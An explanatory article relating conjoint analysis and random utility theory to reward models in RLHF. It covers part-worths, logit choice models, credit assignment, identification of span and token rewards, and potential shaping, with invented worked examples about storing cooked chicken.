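# Inferring the value of the parts of an AI response from choices between whole responses

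## What is a part-worth, and what would it be in an AI's answer?

Conjoint analysis is a family of survey methods that estimate how much people value each feature of a thing from their judgements of the whole thing. For example, a respondent might choose between two hotel rooms that differ in price, size and breakfast. After many such choices, researchers use a statistical model to estimate how much each price, size and kind of breakfast added to a room's appeal. Market researchers took up the method around 1970, and economists, political scientists and health researchers now use it too.

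Developers of AI chatbots collect data of much the same form. A rater reads two complete answers to one question and marks the better one. The label applies to the whole answer and does not record whether the rater cared about the facts, the tone or the warning at the end. Developers train language models on such labels, and many of them would like to know which sentences or reasoning steps led to the rater's choice, since feedback on particular passages could make training more efficient. Conjoint analysts have worked for half a century on this problem of inferring the values of parts from judgments of wholes.

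### Attributes, levels and profiles

Green, Krieger and Wind (2001), in *Thirty Years of Conjoint Analysis*, describe a study in which researchers broke a credit card down into twelve attributes, including the annual price, the cash rebate and the insurance on rental cars. Each attribute had between two and six levels. The price could be $0, $10, $20, $50, $80 or $100 a year, and the card either came with a discount on airport limousines or did not. A profile is a card with one level chosen for every attribute, such as one with a price of $50 a year, $30,000 of rental-car insurance, no baggage insurance, and so on. The 35 levels combine into 186,624 cards, far more than anyone could evaluate, so the researchers picked 64 profiles in which the attributes were uncorrelated, and each respondent considered only eight of those.

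A part-worth is the amount that one level of an attribute adds to a profile's utility, a number for how desirable the whole profile is to the person judging it. Analysts put the part-worths of all attributes on one scale to show trade-offs, often with each attribute's least attractive level at zero. For example, if cutting the price from $50 to $20 adds as much utility as including rental-car insurance, the customer should accept either improvement in place of the other.

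Part-worths also leave open how preference changes with the amount of an attribute. Green and his co-authors contrast them with a "vector" model, in which appeal rises in proportion to the amount, and an "ideal-point" model, in which appeal falls with distance from some best amount. For the length of a chatbot's answer, every extra word would add the same appeal under the vector model, while the ideal-point model would assume a best length. An analyst who estimates separate part-worths for short, medium and long answers doesn't have to assume either pattern.

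Political scientists use the same method to study voters. In *Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2019) showed 503 online respondents fifteen pairs each of imaginary candidates for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination. A table described each candidate by ten attributes, such as gender, previous occupation and position on climate change. A computer chose the level of each attribute at random, independently of the others. A candidate's gender therefore did not predict their position on climate change, and the researchers could attribute a difference in support to one or the other.

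### From a theory of measurement to a theory of choice

The word "conjoint" comes from mathematical psychology. In 1964 R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey published a theory of "conjoint measurement", a set of axioms about rankings. If a person's ranking of all combinations of components satisfies the axioms, they rank as if adding (or, in some versions, multiplying) a separate value for each component. Paul Green, a marketing professor at the Wharton School, and Vithala Rao applied the idea to market research in 1971. Green (1986), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalled their paper as a first attempt to use conjoint techniques to measure preferences in marketing.

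Marketing already had a rival tool, the perceptual map, which places brands as points in a space of perceived similarity. According to Green and his co-authors, the maps were better at diagnosis than at prediction, and a desired move on the map corresponded to no unique set of physical changes to the product. Conjoint analysis avoided this problem by starting from levels that the researcher specified and a company could build. Knowledge at Wharton's *It's Not Easy Being Paul Green* reports that Green's first commercial application was for Bissell, a maker of spot-cleaning equipment. A later study for Marriott led to the Courtyard hotel chain.

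The early studies asked people to rank or rate profiles. During the 1980s, researchers developed choice-based designs. In these designs, respondents repeatedly pick one profile from a small set (Haaijer and Wedel, *Conjoint Choice Experiments*). Choosing resembles buying more closely than rating does, and *From Prompts to Preferences* (Brauner, 2026) calls the choice-based form the standard paradigm today.

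Researchers disagree about whether choice experiments should be called "conjoint". Louviere, Flynn and Carson (2010) argue in *Discrete Choice Experiments Are Not Conjoint Analysis* that choice experiments and conjoint analysis have different foundations. Conjoint measurement concerns the behaviour of numbers and has no theory of error, so when people's rankings violate an axiom, as they usually do, the analyst can't tell how many violations are too many. Choice experiments rest on random utility theory, which concerns human behaviour and includes a theory of error. Most marketers and political scientists still use "conjoint" for both. The objection matters for AI because reward learning took its mathematics from the theory of choice.

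### Adding up the parts and predicting a choice

In its simplest form the part-worth model is a sum:

U(profile) = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

Each w is the part-worth of the profile's level on one attribute. Adding them up is one possible composition rule, an assumption about how the values of the parts combine into the value of the whole.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how long cooked chicken keeps in the fridge. The answer may contain any of four parts. Their part-worths are invented for this example, and a part that is absent counts as zero.

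| Part | How it might read | Part-worth |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | "It keeps for three to four days." | +2 |
| Useful caution | "Refrigerate it within two hours of cooking." | +1 |
| Source | "The US Department of Agriculture gives this figure." | +0.5 |
| Filler | "Great question, and one that many people ask!" | −0.5 |

An answer with the correct figure and the filler has a utility of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and one with the correct figure and the caution has a utility of 2 + 1 = 3. A perfectly consistent rater would always pick the second, but real raters waver, overlook things and differ from one another.

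Random utility theory makes room for this. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed it in 1927 and the economist Daniel McFadden later extended it from pairs to larger sets of options. As Louviere and colleagues set it out, each option has a systematic utility plus a random term that stands for everything the analyst cannot observe, and the person picks the option with the higher total. McFadden assumed that the random terms are independent draws from one Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a slight skew. The difference between two such draws follows a logistic curve, and this gives the logit choice model:

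P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U(A) − U(B)))

The two answers about chicken differ in utility by 1.5, so the probability that the rater prefers the one with the caution is 1 / (1 + e^−1.5), or about 0.82. Each additional point of utility multiplies the odds by e, roughly 2.7. Adding a source, worth half a point, to one of two otherwise equal answers raises the probability that the rater prefers it from 0.5 to only about 0.62.

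An answer that leaves out the storage time but includes the caution and the source also has a utility of 1.5, so the model gives it an even chance of being chosen over the answer with the correct figure and filler. In an additive model, enough minor virtues always make up for a missing major one. Whether raters judge that way is an empirical question.

### The same formula with a neural network inside

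In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a model for paired comparisons in which every item has a positive strength and beats a rival with a probability equal to its share of their combined strength. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gets from this model to current practice by writing each strength as e raised to a score, which makes the share the logistic function of the difference between the scores. For pairs, the Bradley–Terry model is therefore the same formula as the logit choice model. In the running example the strengths are e^1.5 ≈ 4.5 and e^3 ≈ 20.1, and 20.1 out of 24.6 is again 0.82.

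A reward model is a neural network that produces such a score for any answer to any prompt. Developers usually build one by taking a language model, which normally predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word), and replacing its output layer with a small component that turns the network's final internal state into a single number. They then train it on pairs of answers, where the loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. With the scores above, the loss is about 0.2 if the rater picked the answer with the caution and about 1.7 if the rater picked the one with filler. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this as maximum likelihood estimation of a choice model, which is also how analysts commonly fit choice-based conjoint data. *Semiparametric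 Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise relates preference training to McFadden's 1974 work.

The difference is in what goes into the formula. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the reward as a weighted sum of features, r = η · φ, where φ is the list of numbers the language model uses to represent the prompt and answer, and η is a list of weights. If φ were fixed, estimating η would be an ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. This is formally a part-worth model, with η as the part-worths. But the credit-card study had 35 levels, which leaves 23 free numbers once one level of each attribute is set to zero, and a researcher had written down what each one meant. LLaMA 7B, a small language model by current standards, represents a text with 4,096 numbers that nobody named or chose, and developers usually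 let training change those numbers too. These features are more like the dimensions of the old perceptual maps than the levels of a conjoint study. They may predict preferences very well, yet a writer may not be able to use them to work out which sentence to change.

Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on chatbots, in which a single preference label could have several explanations. The question was who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and recommended checking the latest sources. The rater preferred the second answer, which is correct but also longer and more cautious, so the label fits a preference for long or careful answers just as well as a preference for correct ones. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from the course that accompanies the textbook, notes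 that one number has to combine helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste with the effects of the annotator's culture and the design of the labelling interface. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

### From a score for the whole to rewards for the parts

In the classic method, developers first train a language model to imitate good answers. They then collect comparisons and fit the reward model to them. Finally, the language model writes answers to new prompts, and an algorithm adjusts it to make high-scoring answers more likely. At this stage researchers call the language model a policy, meaning a rule for choosing the next token. A penalty for moving away from the starting model keeps the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model. InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained this way shortly before ChatGPT,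 used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final stage. Current methods have many more rounds, and for mathematics and code they often replace the reward model with an automatic check of the result. Developers still rely mainly on preference comparisons where no such check exists, as with explanations, advice or tone.

The policy writes an answer one token at a time, but the reward model scores only the finished answer. The credit assignment problem is how to divide the credit for that score among the tokens. For example, a policy's answers about chicken might include the correct figure half the time and the filler half the time, independently, and nothing else. The average utility is then 0.75. A standard algorithm makes every token of an above-average answer more likely and every token of a below-average answer less likely. An answer with both the figure and the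 filler scores 1.5, which is 0.75 above average, so the algorithm reinforces the filler along with the figure. An answer with only the filler scores −0.5, which is 1.25 below average, so the algorithm penalizes the filler for the missing figure. Over many answers, the signal for the filler averages −0.25, which correctly makes the filler less likely. But each individual signal is one point above or below that average, depending only on whether the answer included the figure.

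A model trained on one score per answer therefore learns the right behavior, but slowly. In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue for finer-grained rewards because a single reward for the entire text increases the variance of the updates, so training needs more examples. The problem gets worse as answers get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of the field, calls credit assignment the core bottleneck in training models to reason and to act as agents, and links its severity to the complexity of the model's output.

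A dense reward gives a value to each span of the answer instead of one value to the whole. If the filler had its own reward of −0.5, the policy would get the same training signal about it from every answer that contained it. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes methods that score reasoning steps, longer segments or individual tokens. The best-known kind, the process reward model, scores each intermediate step of a solution. It usually learns from labels that mark individual steps as correct or incorrect, which comparisons between whole responses don't provide.

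A model can also output a number for every token without having learned anything specific about any of them. Lambert's textbook describes outcome reward models, which developers train by labeling every token of a solution according to whether the final answer was right. The model scores each token, but the labels provide only one fact per solution, so a mistaken step on the way to a correct answer gets the label "correct".

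Researchers disagree about how finely a dense reward should divide a response. *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that raters judge sentences or other units of meaning, for example by whether a claim is correct or a refusal is appropriate, and that single tokens often have no interpretable value out of context. It also argues that when labels are noisy and cover only whole responses, refining them down to tokens can amplify the noise and destabilise training. Its method divides the score among sentences first, then makes only bounded adjustments within each sentence.

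### Two kinds of part

A "part" of an answer can be an attribute or a span. An attribute is a property of the whole response, such as its length, correctness or tone. A span is a stretch of its text, which may be a token, a sentence, a segment or a reasoning step. Each of the four parts of the chicken answer is both a property of the answer and a sentence in it, but in most real answers attributes and spans don't correspond one to one. A friendly tone, for example, has no sentence of its own. The correctness of a legal explanation may depend on how five sentences fit together, and a single sentence may contribute to accuracy, length and tone.

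Conjoint analysts benefit from listing the attributes in advance and repeating the same levels across many profiles. The candidate study generated about 15,000 profiles, and each of its three positions on health care appeared in thousands of them, combined with many different ages, occupations and views on immigration. An analyst can therefore estimate what a position is worth by comparing how often people chose profiles with it and without it.

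A study can keep these advantages when it presents the options as running text. Brauner's survey platform has a language model turn each profile into a scenario of three to five sentences, which respondents read in place of a table. The researcher still knows the level of every attribute, because the levels were in the prompt. It also matters little whether the chooser is human. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) fits a logit model to a language model's choices between simulated ways of running an emergency department. Two known outcomes describe each option, and the ratio of their fitted coefficients gives their relative weight.

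The spans of an ordinary chatbot answer have neither advantage. A full sentence rarely recurs word for word, so nobody can collect hundreds of choices between answers with and without it. Tokens recur constantly, but their value changes from one place to the next. Yin and colleagues point to tokens such as "Brit" and "ce", which have no clear meaning until later tokens complete them. Context changes the value of whole sentences too. "Refrigerate it within two hours of cooking" is a useful caution the first time it appears, but filler if the answer has already given that advice.

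A neural network makes up for some of this by generalising, since it can treat two differently worded cautions as similar and learn from both. But it relies on the similarities it has learned instead of a conjoint analyst's design, and no one has checked in advance that these separate a caution from the length it adds or from the correct answers it tends to accompany. Much of what conjoint analysis has established applies directly to the attributes of a response. For spans, each result depends on whether something in the data or the model can replace the missing list and the missing repetition.

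## When do choices between wholes fix the worth of the parts?

Even with a fixed list of attributes, choices between whole answers may not settle what each attribute is worth. Some people's preferences can't be reproduced by adding up part-worths, the values assigned to each attribute. Around 1960, mathematicians studied the conditions an ordering of wholes must meet for such a sum to reproduce it. Other preferences fit several sets of part-worths equally well, which statisticians call a problem of identification. Part-worths are identified if unlimited data of a given kind would leave only one possible set, apart from harmless changes of origin and unit.

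### When a sum can reproduce an ordering

People can measure length by laying rods end to end, because the length of two rods together is the sum of their lengths. The physicist Norman Campbell argued that psychologists had no comparable way of combining things and so could not measure anything. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, list the properties such an operation needs, including that order must not matter and that a thing combined with a copy of itself must exceed the original. The value of combined sentences has neither property, because swapping two sentences can ruin an explanation and repeating a caution adds nothing.

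Conjoint measurement needs only a person's ordering of combinations of levels, with no combining operation. The economist Gérard Debreu published one version in 1960, in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, and Luce and Tukey arrived at theirs independently. According to Luce and Suppes, Debreu wanted to show economists how to build a numerical utility scale from indifference curves, which connect combinations that a person likes equally. Luce and Tukey used algebra instead of topology, and their approach includes Debreu's as a special case.

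Suppose answers vary in accuracy (vague, roughly right or exact) and in tone (curt, plain or warm), and a rater orders the nine combinations. A sum of part-worths can reproduce that order only if the rater can compare any two combinations and the comparisons are transitive, meaning that if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, review other models that allow intransitive preferences.

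The ordering must also satisfy independence, which psychologists call single cancellation. If a warm exact answer beats a warm vague one, then a curt exact answer must beat a curt vague one, because whatever tone the two answers share cancels out. Luce and Suppes describe this graphically. If a researcher plots preference against accuracy, with a separate curve for each tone, the curves must not cross. A rater who likes warmth in correct answers but finds it grating in wrong ones violates independence.

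Independence is not enough. In this invented ordering, 9 marks the best answer and 1 the worst:

| | Curt | Plain | Warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Roughly right | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Exact | 5 | 7 | 9 |

Every row rises from left to right and every column rises from top to bottom, so independence holds. But consider three of the comparisons:

- A vague, plain answer (3) beats a roughly right, curt one (2).
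- A roughly right, warm answer (8) beats an exact, plain one (7).
- An exact, curt answer (5) beats a vague, warm one (4).

The three winners contain each level of accuracy once and each tone once, and so do the three losers. In an additive model, the two groups therefore have the same total utility. But each winner must have more utility than the loser it beat, so the winners' total must also be higher. This contradiction means that no part-worths fit this table, even though the rater always prefers more accuracy and more warmth.

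Double cancellation rules out such tables. The first comparison implies that going from curt to plain adds more value than going from vague to roughly right. The second implies that going from plain to warm adds more value than going from roughly right to exact. Going from curt to warm must therefore add more value than going from vague to exact, so the vague, warm answer should have won the third comparison. Luce and Suppes use a version for ties, the Thomsen condition, in which two indifferences of this kind must imply a third.

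The two remaining conditions are solvability and the Archimedean condition. Solvability means that a change in one attribute can be offset exactly by a change in another. The weaker, "restricted" form requires only that if one level of tone makes an answer better than some target and another makes it worse, an intermediate level makes it exactly as good. The Archimedean condition rules out infinitely large differences in value. If each extra detail adds the same value, enough extra details must outweigh any other advantage. A rater would violate this condition if no amount of detail could make up for a wrong storage time in their judgment.

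An ordering that meets all these conditions has an additive representation. Wakker (1988) proves in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations* that when three or more attributes matter, a continuous ordering needs only a general form of independence. If two answers have the same level of some attribute, changing both to another shared level must not change the preference between them. For example, a rater who prefers a correct figure without a caution to a caution without a figure must do so whether both answers cite a source or neither does. The Thomsen condition then follows and needs no separate test.

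However, continuity is a strong assumption for most attributes of an answer. A source, for example, is either there or not. Christophe Gonzales points out that requiring solvability for every attribute excludes applications in which some are discrete. Gonzales also gives an example in which only two attributes are solvable and independence no longer implies the Thomsen condition. Assuming continuity is also not always harmless. Wakker constructs a case in which observations contradict none of the conditions individually but contradict them in combination.

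Mathematicians have found exact conditions for finite lists of levels. These conditions extend the counting argument about the table to longer and longer sets of comparisons, and Wakker notes that they form an infinite sequence with no straightforward way to test them all. For any particular finite set of choices, though, a computer can search for part-worths that satisfy every choice.

### What the resulting numbers mean

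Suppose f gives the part-worth of each level of accuracy and g the part-worth of each tone. Luce and Suppes state that the only other scales that work equally well have the form

r·f + s and r·g + t

where r is any positive number, and s and t are any numbers at all. Each attribute has its own free origin, but the attributes share one unit. It is therefore meaningful to claim that moving from vague to exact is worth twice as much as moving from curt to warm. It is not meaningful to claim that "exact" is worth twice as much as "warm", since changing s or t would alter the ratio.

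This uniqueness depends on solvability. With a finite list of levels, two sets of part-worths may produce the same ordering of wholes even if they differ in more than origin and unit. *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* began the study of when this cannot happen.

### Comparisons as equations

Choice data are a collection of pairs, each with a winner, rather than a complete ordering. The same pair may have different winners when it is repeated, and the logit model allows for this.

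Write each answer about chicken as a list of ones and zeros for the correct figure, the caution, the source and the filler. The answer with the figure and the caution is (1, 1, 0, 0), and the one with the figure and the filler is (1, 0, 0, 1). Subtracting the second list from the first gives the difference vector d = (0, 1, 0, −1). The logit model then implies

log odds of choosing A over B = w · d

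The log odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's probability of winning to B's. The product w · d is the sum of the entries of d, each multiplied by its corresponding part-worth. With the part-worths from the earlier example, w = (2, 1, 0.5, −0.5), the sum is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

If enough raters judge the same kind of pair, an analyst can learn its log odds as precisely as desired. Each kind of pair then supplies one linear equation in the part-worths:

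| First answer | Second answer | Difference d | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure, caution | Figure, filler | (0, 1, 0, −1) | 1.5 |
| Figure | Caution | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| Figure, source | Figure | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0.5 |
| Caution, filler | Caution | (0, 0, 0, 1) | −0.5 |

The last row gives the filler's part-worth as −0.5. The first row then gives 1 for the caution, the second 2 for the figure, and the third 0.5 for the source. Finding these four unknowns required four independent equations.

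Without the last row, the data no longer determine the part-worths. Adding 1 to the part-worths of the figure, the caution and the filler leaves every remaining prediction unchanged. But under the resulting part-worths, (3, 2, 0.5, 0.5), the filler wrongly appears to improve an answer. Collecting more labels on the same three kinds of pair would not reveal the mistake, however many were added.

For choices between whole responses to fix the part-worths, the difference vectors must span the whole space of parts. This means that, for each part, some weighted combination of the observed differences isolates it from all the others. If the differences don't span the space, there is a list of numbers v, not all zero, for which v · d = 0 for every observed difference d. Adding any multiple of v to the part-worths then changes no prediction. If the differences do span the space, the logit model has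 only one solution. Whether real data meet this condition depends on which parts vary between responses, which is a question of design, but a few failures are easy to describe.

#### Parts that always occur together

Suppose every answer either includes both the caution and a named source or includes neither. Their entries in d are then always equal, so the data determine only their combined worth of 1.5. The caution could be worth 1 and the source 0.5, or the caution 3 and the source −1.5.

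Software will usually produce an estimate anyway. A common technique adds a small penalty on the squares of the part-worths, which would split the total evenly, giving 0.75 to each. The even split comes entirely from the penalty. If a developer used these estimates as a dense reward, the policy would receive 0.75 for adding a source without a caution, although no rater had seen such an answer. Reward models trained on whole responses can still be accurate on held-out pairs, because those pairs contain the same combinations.

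#### Parts that both answers share

A part that appears in both answers has a zero in d, so it doesn't affect the comparison. In the first row of the table, the correct figure has no effect, even though it is the most valuable part of either answer. Two answers from the same language model often share parts such as the main fact, the structure and a closing offer of help, and a choice between them gives no information about what those shared parts are worth.

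Survey researchers face the same problem when both profiles have the same level of an attribute. In a supplement to *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments*, Ganter shows that each profile then has a one-half chance of being chosen, averaged over the other attributes. This limits the average marginal component effect (AMCE), a measure that political scientists commonly report. The AMCE is the change in a profile's probability of being chosen when one attribute changes level, averaged over the other attributes. Ganter proves that it can't exceed 1 − 1/L when an attribute has L equally likely levels. With two levels the maximum is 0.5, even if every respondent always picks the profile with the better level. With four levels it is 0.75. So a larger AMCE doesn't by itself show a stronger preference when the attributes have different numbers of levels.

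#### Anything that depends on the prompt alone

Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so anything that adds equally to the score of every answer to that prompt also cancels out. A reward model could add 10 to the score of every answer about food and subtract 10 from the score of every answer about tax without changing any predicted choice. So comparisons within prompts can't show whether an answer about chicken is better than one about tax deductions, even though the model scores both on what looks like one scale.

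For training the policy, this is mostly harmless because the policy only has to choose between answers to the same prompt. But a prompt can change how much a part is worth. If raters value a caution more in answers to medical questions, the difference affects their choices whenever only one of two medical answers contains a caution. Conjoint analysts treat a respondent's age or income the same way. Age or income can't make every option more attractive relative to the others, but it can change how much the respondent cares about price.

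### The free origin

Choices depend only on differences in utility, so the zero point of each attribute is arbitrary. If part-worths of 0, 0.4 and 0.1 describe short, medium and long answers, then −0.4, 0 and −0.3 describe the same preferences. Analysts can therefore set one level of each attribute, the reference level, to zero, and the other part-worths are then gains or losses relative to it. Someone who reads that long answers have a part-worth of −0.3 needs to know that the reference was a medium answer, because long answers are still preferred to short ones.

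For parts that are either present or absent, such as the filler, absence is the natural reference point. But absence is less clearly defined for text than for a credit card. Removing rental insurance from a card leaves the rest of the card unchanged, while deleting a sentence also shortens the answer and may leave the next sentence without an introduction.

Spans add a further complication because responses contain different numbers of them. Suppose a model gives every sentence a reward and adds the rewards up. If two answers have five sentences each, adding 0.2 to every sentence's reward doesn't change the difference between their scores. If one has five sentences and the other three, it raises the longer answer's relative score by 0.4. The zero point is then no longer arbitrary, because it determines how much the model rewards length. If raters favor longer answers, a model can fit that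 preference by giving every sentence, including filler, a small bonus. Choices constrain token rewards even less, because a token's reward may also depend on the text before it.

### The free unit

The utilities in the logit model have no natural unit either. Suppose a rater's true utilities for the four parts are 4, 2, 1 and −1, and the random part of each judgment is twice as large as in the standard model. The probability of choosing A over B is then

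P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−((V(A) − V(B)) / σ))

where V is the systematic utility and σ, here equal to 2, is the scale of the noise. Dividing by 2 gives exactly the choices of a rater with part-worths 2, 1, 0.5 and −0.5 and a noise scale of 1. The data can't distinguish between them. What the logit model recovers is utility divided by the noise level.

This division doesn't change the ratios between part-worths, so for both raters a caution is worth half as much as the correct figure. But the raw sizes of part-worths from two datasets can't be compared directly. If experts' labels give the correct figure a part-worth of 2 and crowd workers' labels give it 1, the crowd workers may care less about correctness, or they may care equally and judge less carefully. Different noise is a simple explanation if all the crowd workers' part-worths are about half the experts', but not if only the part-worth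 for correctness is. Raters within one dataset may also differ in how noisy their choices are.

The scale of the scores matters when developers train a policy, because they weigh the reward against a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Halving all the scores has the same effect on this balance as doubling the penalty. Noisier labels tend to produce smaller scores, and so a policy that stays closer to the starting model, unless the developer rescales the scores.

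### Why noise is informative

When a rater is perfectly consistent, their choices show which of two answers they consider better, but not by how much.

Without the filler, an answer can contain any combination of the figure, the caution and the source, or none of them, which gives eight possible answers and 28 pairs. A rater with part-worths of 2, 1 and 0.5 for these three parts, who chooses without noise, ranks the eight answers without a tie. From all 28 choices, an analyst can conclude only that the source is worth more than nothing, that the caution is worth more than the source, and that the figure is worth more than the caution and source together. Part-worths of 10, 1 and 0.5 give the same ranking. So the figure might be worth twice as much as the caution or ten times as much, and asking the same rater again wouldn't settle which, because the 28 choices would be the same.

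With noise, the two cases look very different, because how often the rater picks the lower-valued answer shows how far apart the two answers are in value. If the part-worths are 2, 1 and 0.5, the rater picks an answer with only the figure over one with only the caution about 73 percent of the time. If they are 10, 1 and 0.5, that rises to more than 99.9 percent.

Luce and Tukey could get exact scales from noiseless orderings because solvability supplied exact ties. With the original part-worths, for example, three ties fix all the ratios. An answer with a source and filler ties with one that has neither, so the filler is worth minus one source. An answer with a caution and filler ties with one that has only a source, so the caution is worth two sources. An answer with the figure and filler ties with one that has a caution and a source, so the figure is worth four sources. Ordinary preference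 labels record only a winner, so an analyst can detect a tie only by seeing the same kind of pair split evenly many times.

Debreu's 1960 paper connects the two approaches by applying one mathematical result, about families of parallel lines in a plane, to both preferences over independent factors and random choices. Wakker also notes that Jean-Claude Falmagne introduced probabilistic choices into conjoint measurement in 1976, partly to deal with error.

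An analyst who relies on noise must assume its form. The step from 73 percent to a utility difference of 1 depends on the logistic curve. If raters make more errors on long answers, the model will underestimate differences between long answers. A 73 percent majority could also come from raters who each choose consistently but disagree with one another.

The additive logit model also assumes more than the axioms do. A rater who multiplies the values of accuracy and tone can rank responses exactly as one who adds them would, since taking logarithms turns products into sums. But the logit model requires utilities to add up on the scale that determines the choice probabilities. If the products are on that scale, a change in tone will shift the odds more for an accurate answer than for a less accurate one, and an additive logit model will be wrong.

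Perfectly consistent choices also make the usual estimation method fail. That method picks the part-worths that make the observed choices most likely. If some set of part-worths gives the winner a higher utility than the loser in every pair, doubling them all makes every observed choice more likely. For a pair whose utilities differ by 0.5, the predicted probability of the observed choice rises from 0.62 to 0.73 when the part-worths double and to 0.993 when they are ten times as large. Because scaling up the part-worths always improves the fit, there is no best estimate.

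In a small survey, the fitted scores grow without limit when respondents are very consistent or few. Reward models are prone to this even when raters are noisy, because most pairs have only one label and a large network can fit almost any set of labels. Penalizing large weights or stopping training early keeps the scores finite, but their size then depends partly on the penalty or stopping time, and not only on how strongly raters felt.

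### From attributes to spans

A developer can meet the rank condition when the list of attributes is short. Five attributes that are each present or absent have five part-worths, and a few hundred well-varied pairs will usually contain many sets of five independent differences. The developer still has to choose reference levels, and the unit still depends on the noise, but more labels reduce the remaining uncertainty. The developer can then test whether raters actually add up the attributes.

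If every sentence in a dataset is different, the problem is much worse, because each new pair of answers adds more unknown rewards than equations. A pair with five sentences in each answer adds ten unknown rewards and one equation, which fixes the difference between the two totals. A thousand such pairs have 10,000 unknowns and at most 1,000 independent equations, and collecting more pairs widens the gap between unknowns and equations. Repeated labels on the same pair make its equation more precise but don't add another.

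Repeated spans reduce the number of rewards to infer, because a span that appears in many responses needs only one reward if its worth is the same in all of them. For comparisons to determine that reward, the span must also appear alongside different spans and sometimes be in only one of the two responses being compared. The phrase "I hope this helps" may appear in thousands of responses, but if it always follows a friendly explanation, the comparisons determine only the combined worth of the phrase and the friendliness.

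A neural network applies the same weights to the features of every sentence, which creates a kind of recurrence. The rank condition then applies to the differences between the summed features of the two answers in each comparison. With 4,096 fixed features, determining the weights takes at least 4,096 independent differences, which a large preference dataset could supply. The weights would then have one solution, assuming that sentences with the same features are worth the same and that their rewards add up. Training usually adjusts the features too, and in that case even a full set of independent differences doesn't guarantee that only one division of the score among the sentences fits the choices.

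## Which different token rewards explain the same choices?

Because earlier text can turn a useful sentence into filler, many methods let the reward for a span depend on all the text before it. Yin and colleagues, for example, score each segment given the prompt and everything the model has written so far. But this means the same warning has a separate reward after each different opening. Two long responses rarely share more than an opening, so almost every reward occurs in only one response.

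Even unlimited labels on every possible response would not determine the token rewards. A simple change to the rewards can move the credit for an answer from its best sentence to its worst without changing any choice between whole responses.

### Moving credit between sentences

Suppose a chatbot answers the question about chicken in three sentences. The column r gives each sentence's reward, which is again invented, and the column r′ gives a second set of rewards.

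| Sentence | r | Φ before | Φ after | r′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It keeps for three to four days." | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| "Use a sealed container." | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| "If it smells fine, it is still safe." | −1 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | | | 1 |

The last sentence is bad advice, because unsafe food can smell fine. The rewards in r penalize it, while those in r′ give it all the credit for the answer. Both sets total 1, so both predict that raters will prefer this answer about 73 percent of the time over another answer to the same question with a total of 0.

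The number Φ (phi), called a potential, belongs to the text as it stands at each point: the prompt alone, the prompt with one sentence, and so on. The new rewards come from the old ones by the rule

r′ = r + Φ(after) − Φ(before)

The potential after one sentence is also the potential before the next, so the sum adds it once and subtracts it once. Over a whole response, only the two ends remain:

total of r′ = total of r + Φ(end) − Φ(prompt)

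If Φ is zero for every finished response, the first extra term disappears. The other term is the same for all responses to one prompt, so it cancels when a rater compares two of them.

Reinforcement learning researchers call this change potential shaping. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that it never affects which policies are best. A policy that fully maximized r would therefore write answers as good as one that fully maximized r′, although training might go differently along the way. But a developer who used the rewards to find out which sentence raters liked would draw opposite conclusions from r and r′.

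The potential Φ can have a separate value for every unfinished text, because two different texts never turn into the same text, however they continue. In a maze, by contrast, many routes lead to the same square, and Φ can have only one value there. So for text, any two sets of rewards that give every complete response the same total differ only by potential shaping. Φ at any point is the sum of the rewards so far under r′ minus the sum under r. After the first sentence about chicken, Φ is 0 − 2 = −2, as in the table, and at the end it is 1 − 1 = 0.

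In a response of 200 tokens, the first 199 rewards could therefore be anything, as long as the last one brings the sum to the required total. Responses that begin with the same tokens must have the same rewards for those tokens, but the rewards for later tokens can be adjusted to keep each response's total unchanged.

A smaller case shows how much the comparisons leave undetermined. Suppose every response has two sentences, with two options for each. The opening sentences have two rewards and the closing sentences have four, since each closing sentence can follow either opening. Unlimited comparisons among the four possible responses fix three independent differences between total rewards. With six unknowns and three equations, three numbers remain free, namely Φ at the prompt and Φ after each of the two openings. If a closing sentence had to have the same reward after either opening, there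 would be only four unknowns. The comparisons would then fix the difference between the two options in each position, leaving free only the harmless choice of zero point for each position.

### What different kinds of comparison determine

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows what remains undetermined about a reward function even with unlimited data of various kinds. In its setting, an agent moves through a finite set of states, earns a reward for each step, and discounts later rewards. A trajectory is a complete run from a starting state, like a complete response to a prompt. A fragment is any finite stretch of steps.

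| Data | What the data leave undetermined |
|---|---|
| Exact total reward of every whole trajectory | Shaping with Φ = 0 at the start; rewards of steps the agent can never reach |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with one shared value of Φ at every start; rewards of unreachable steps |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories | At least all of the above, and the unit |
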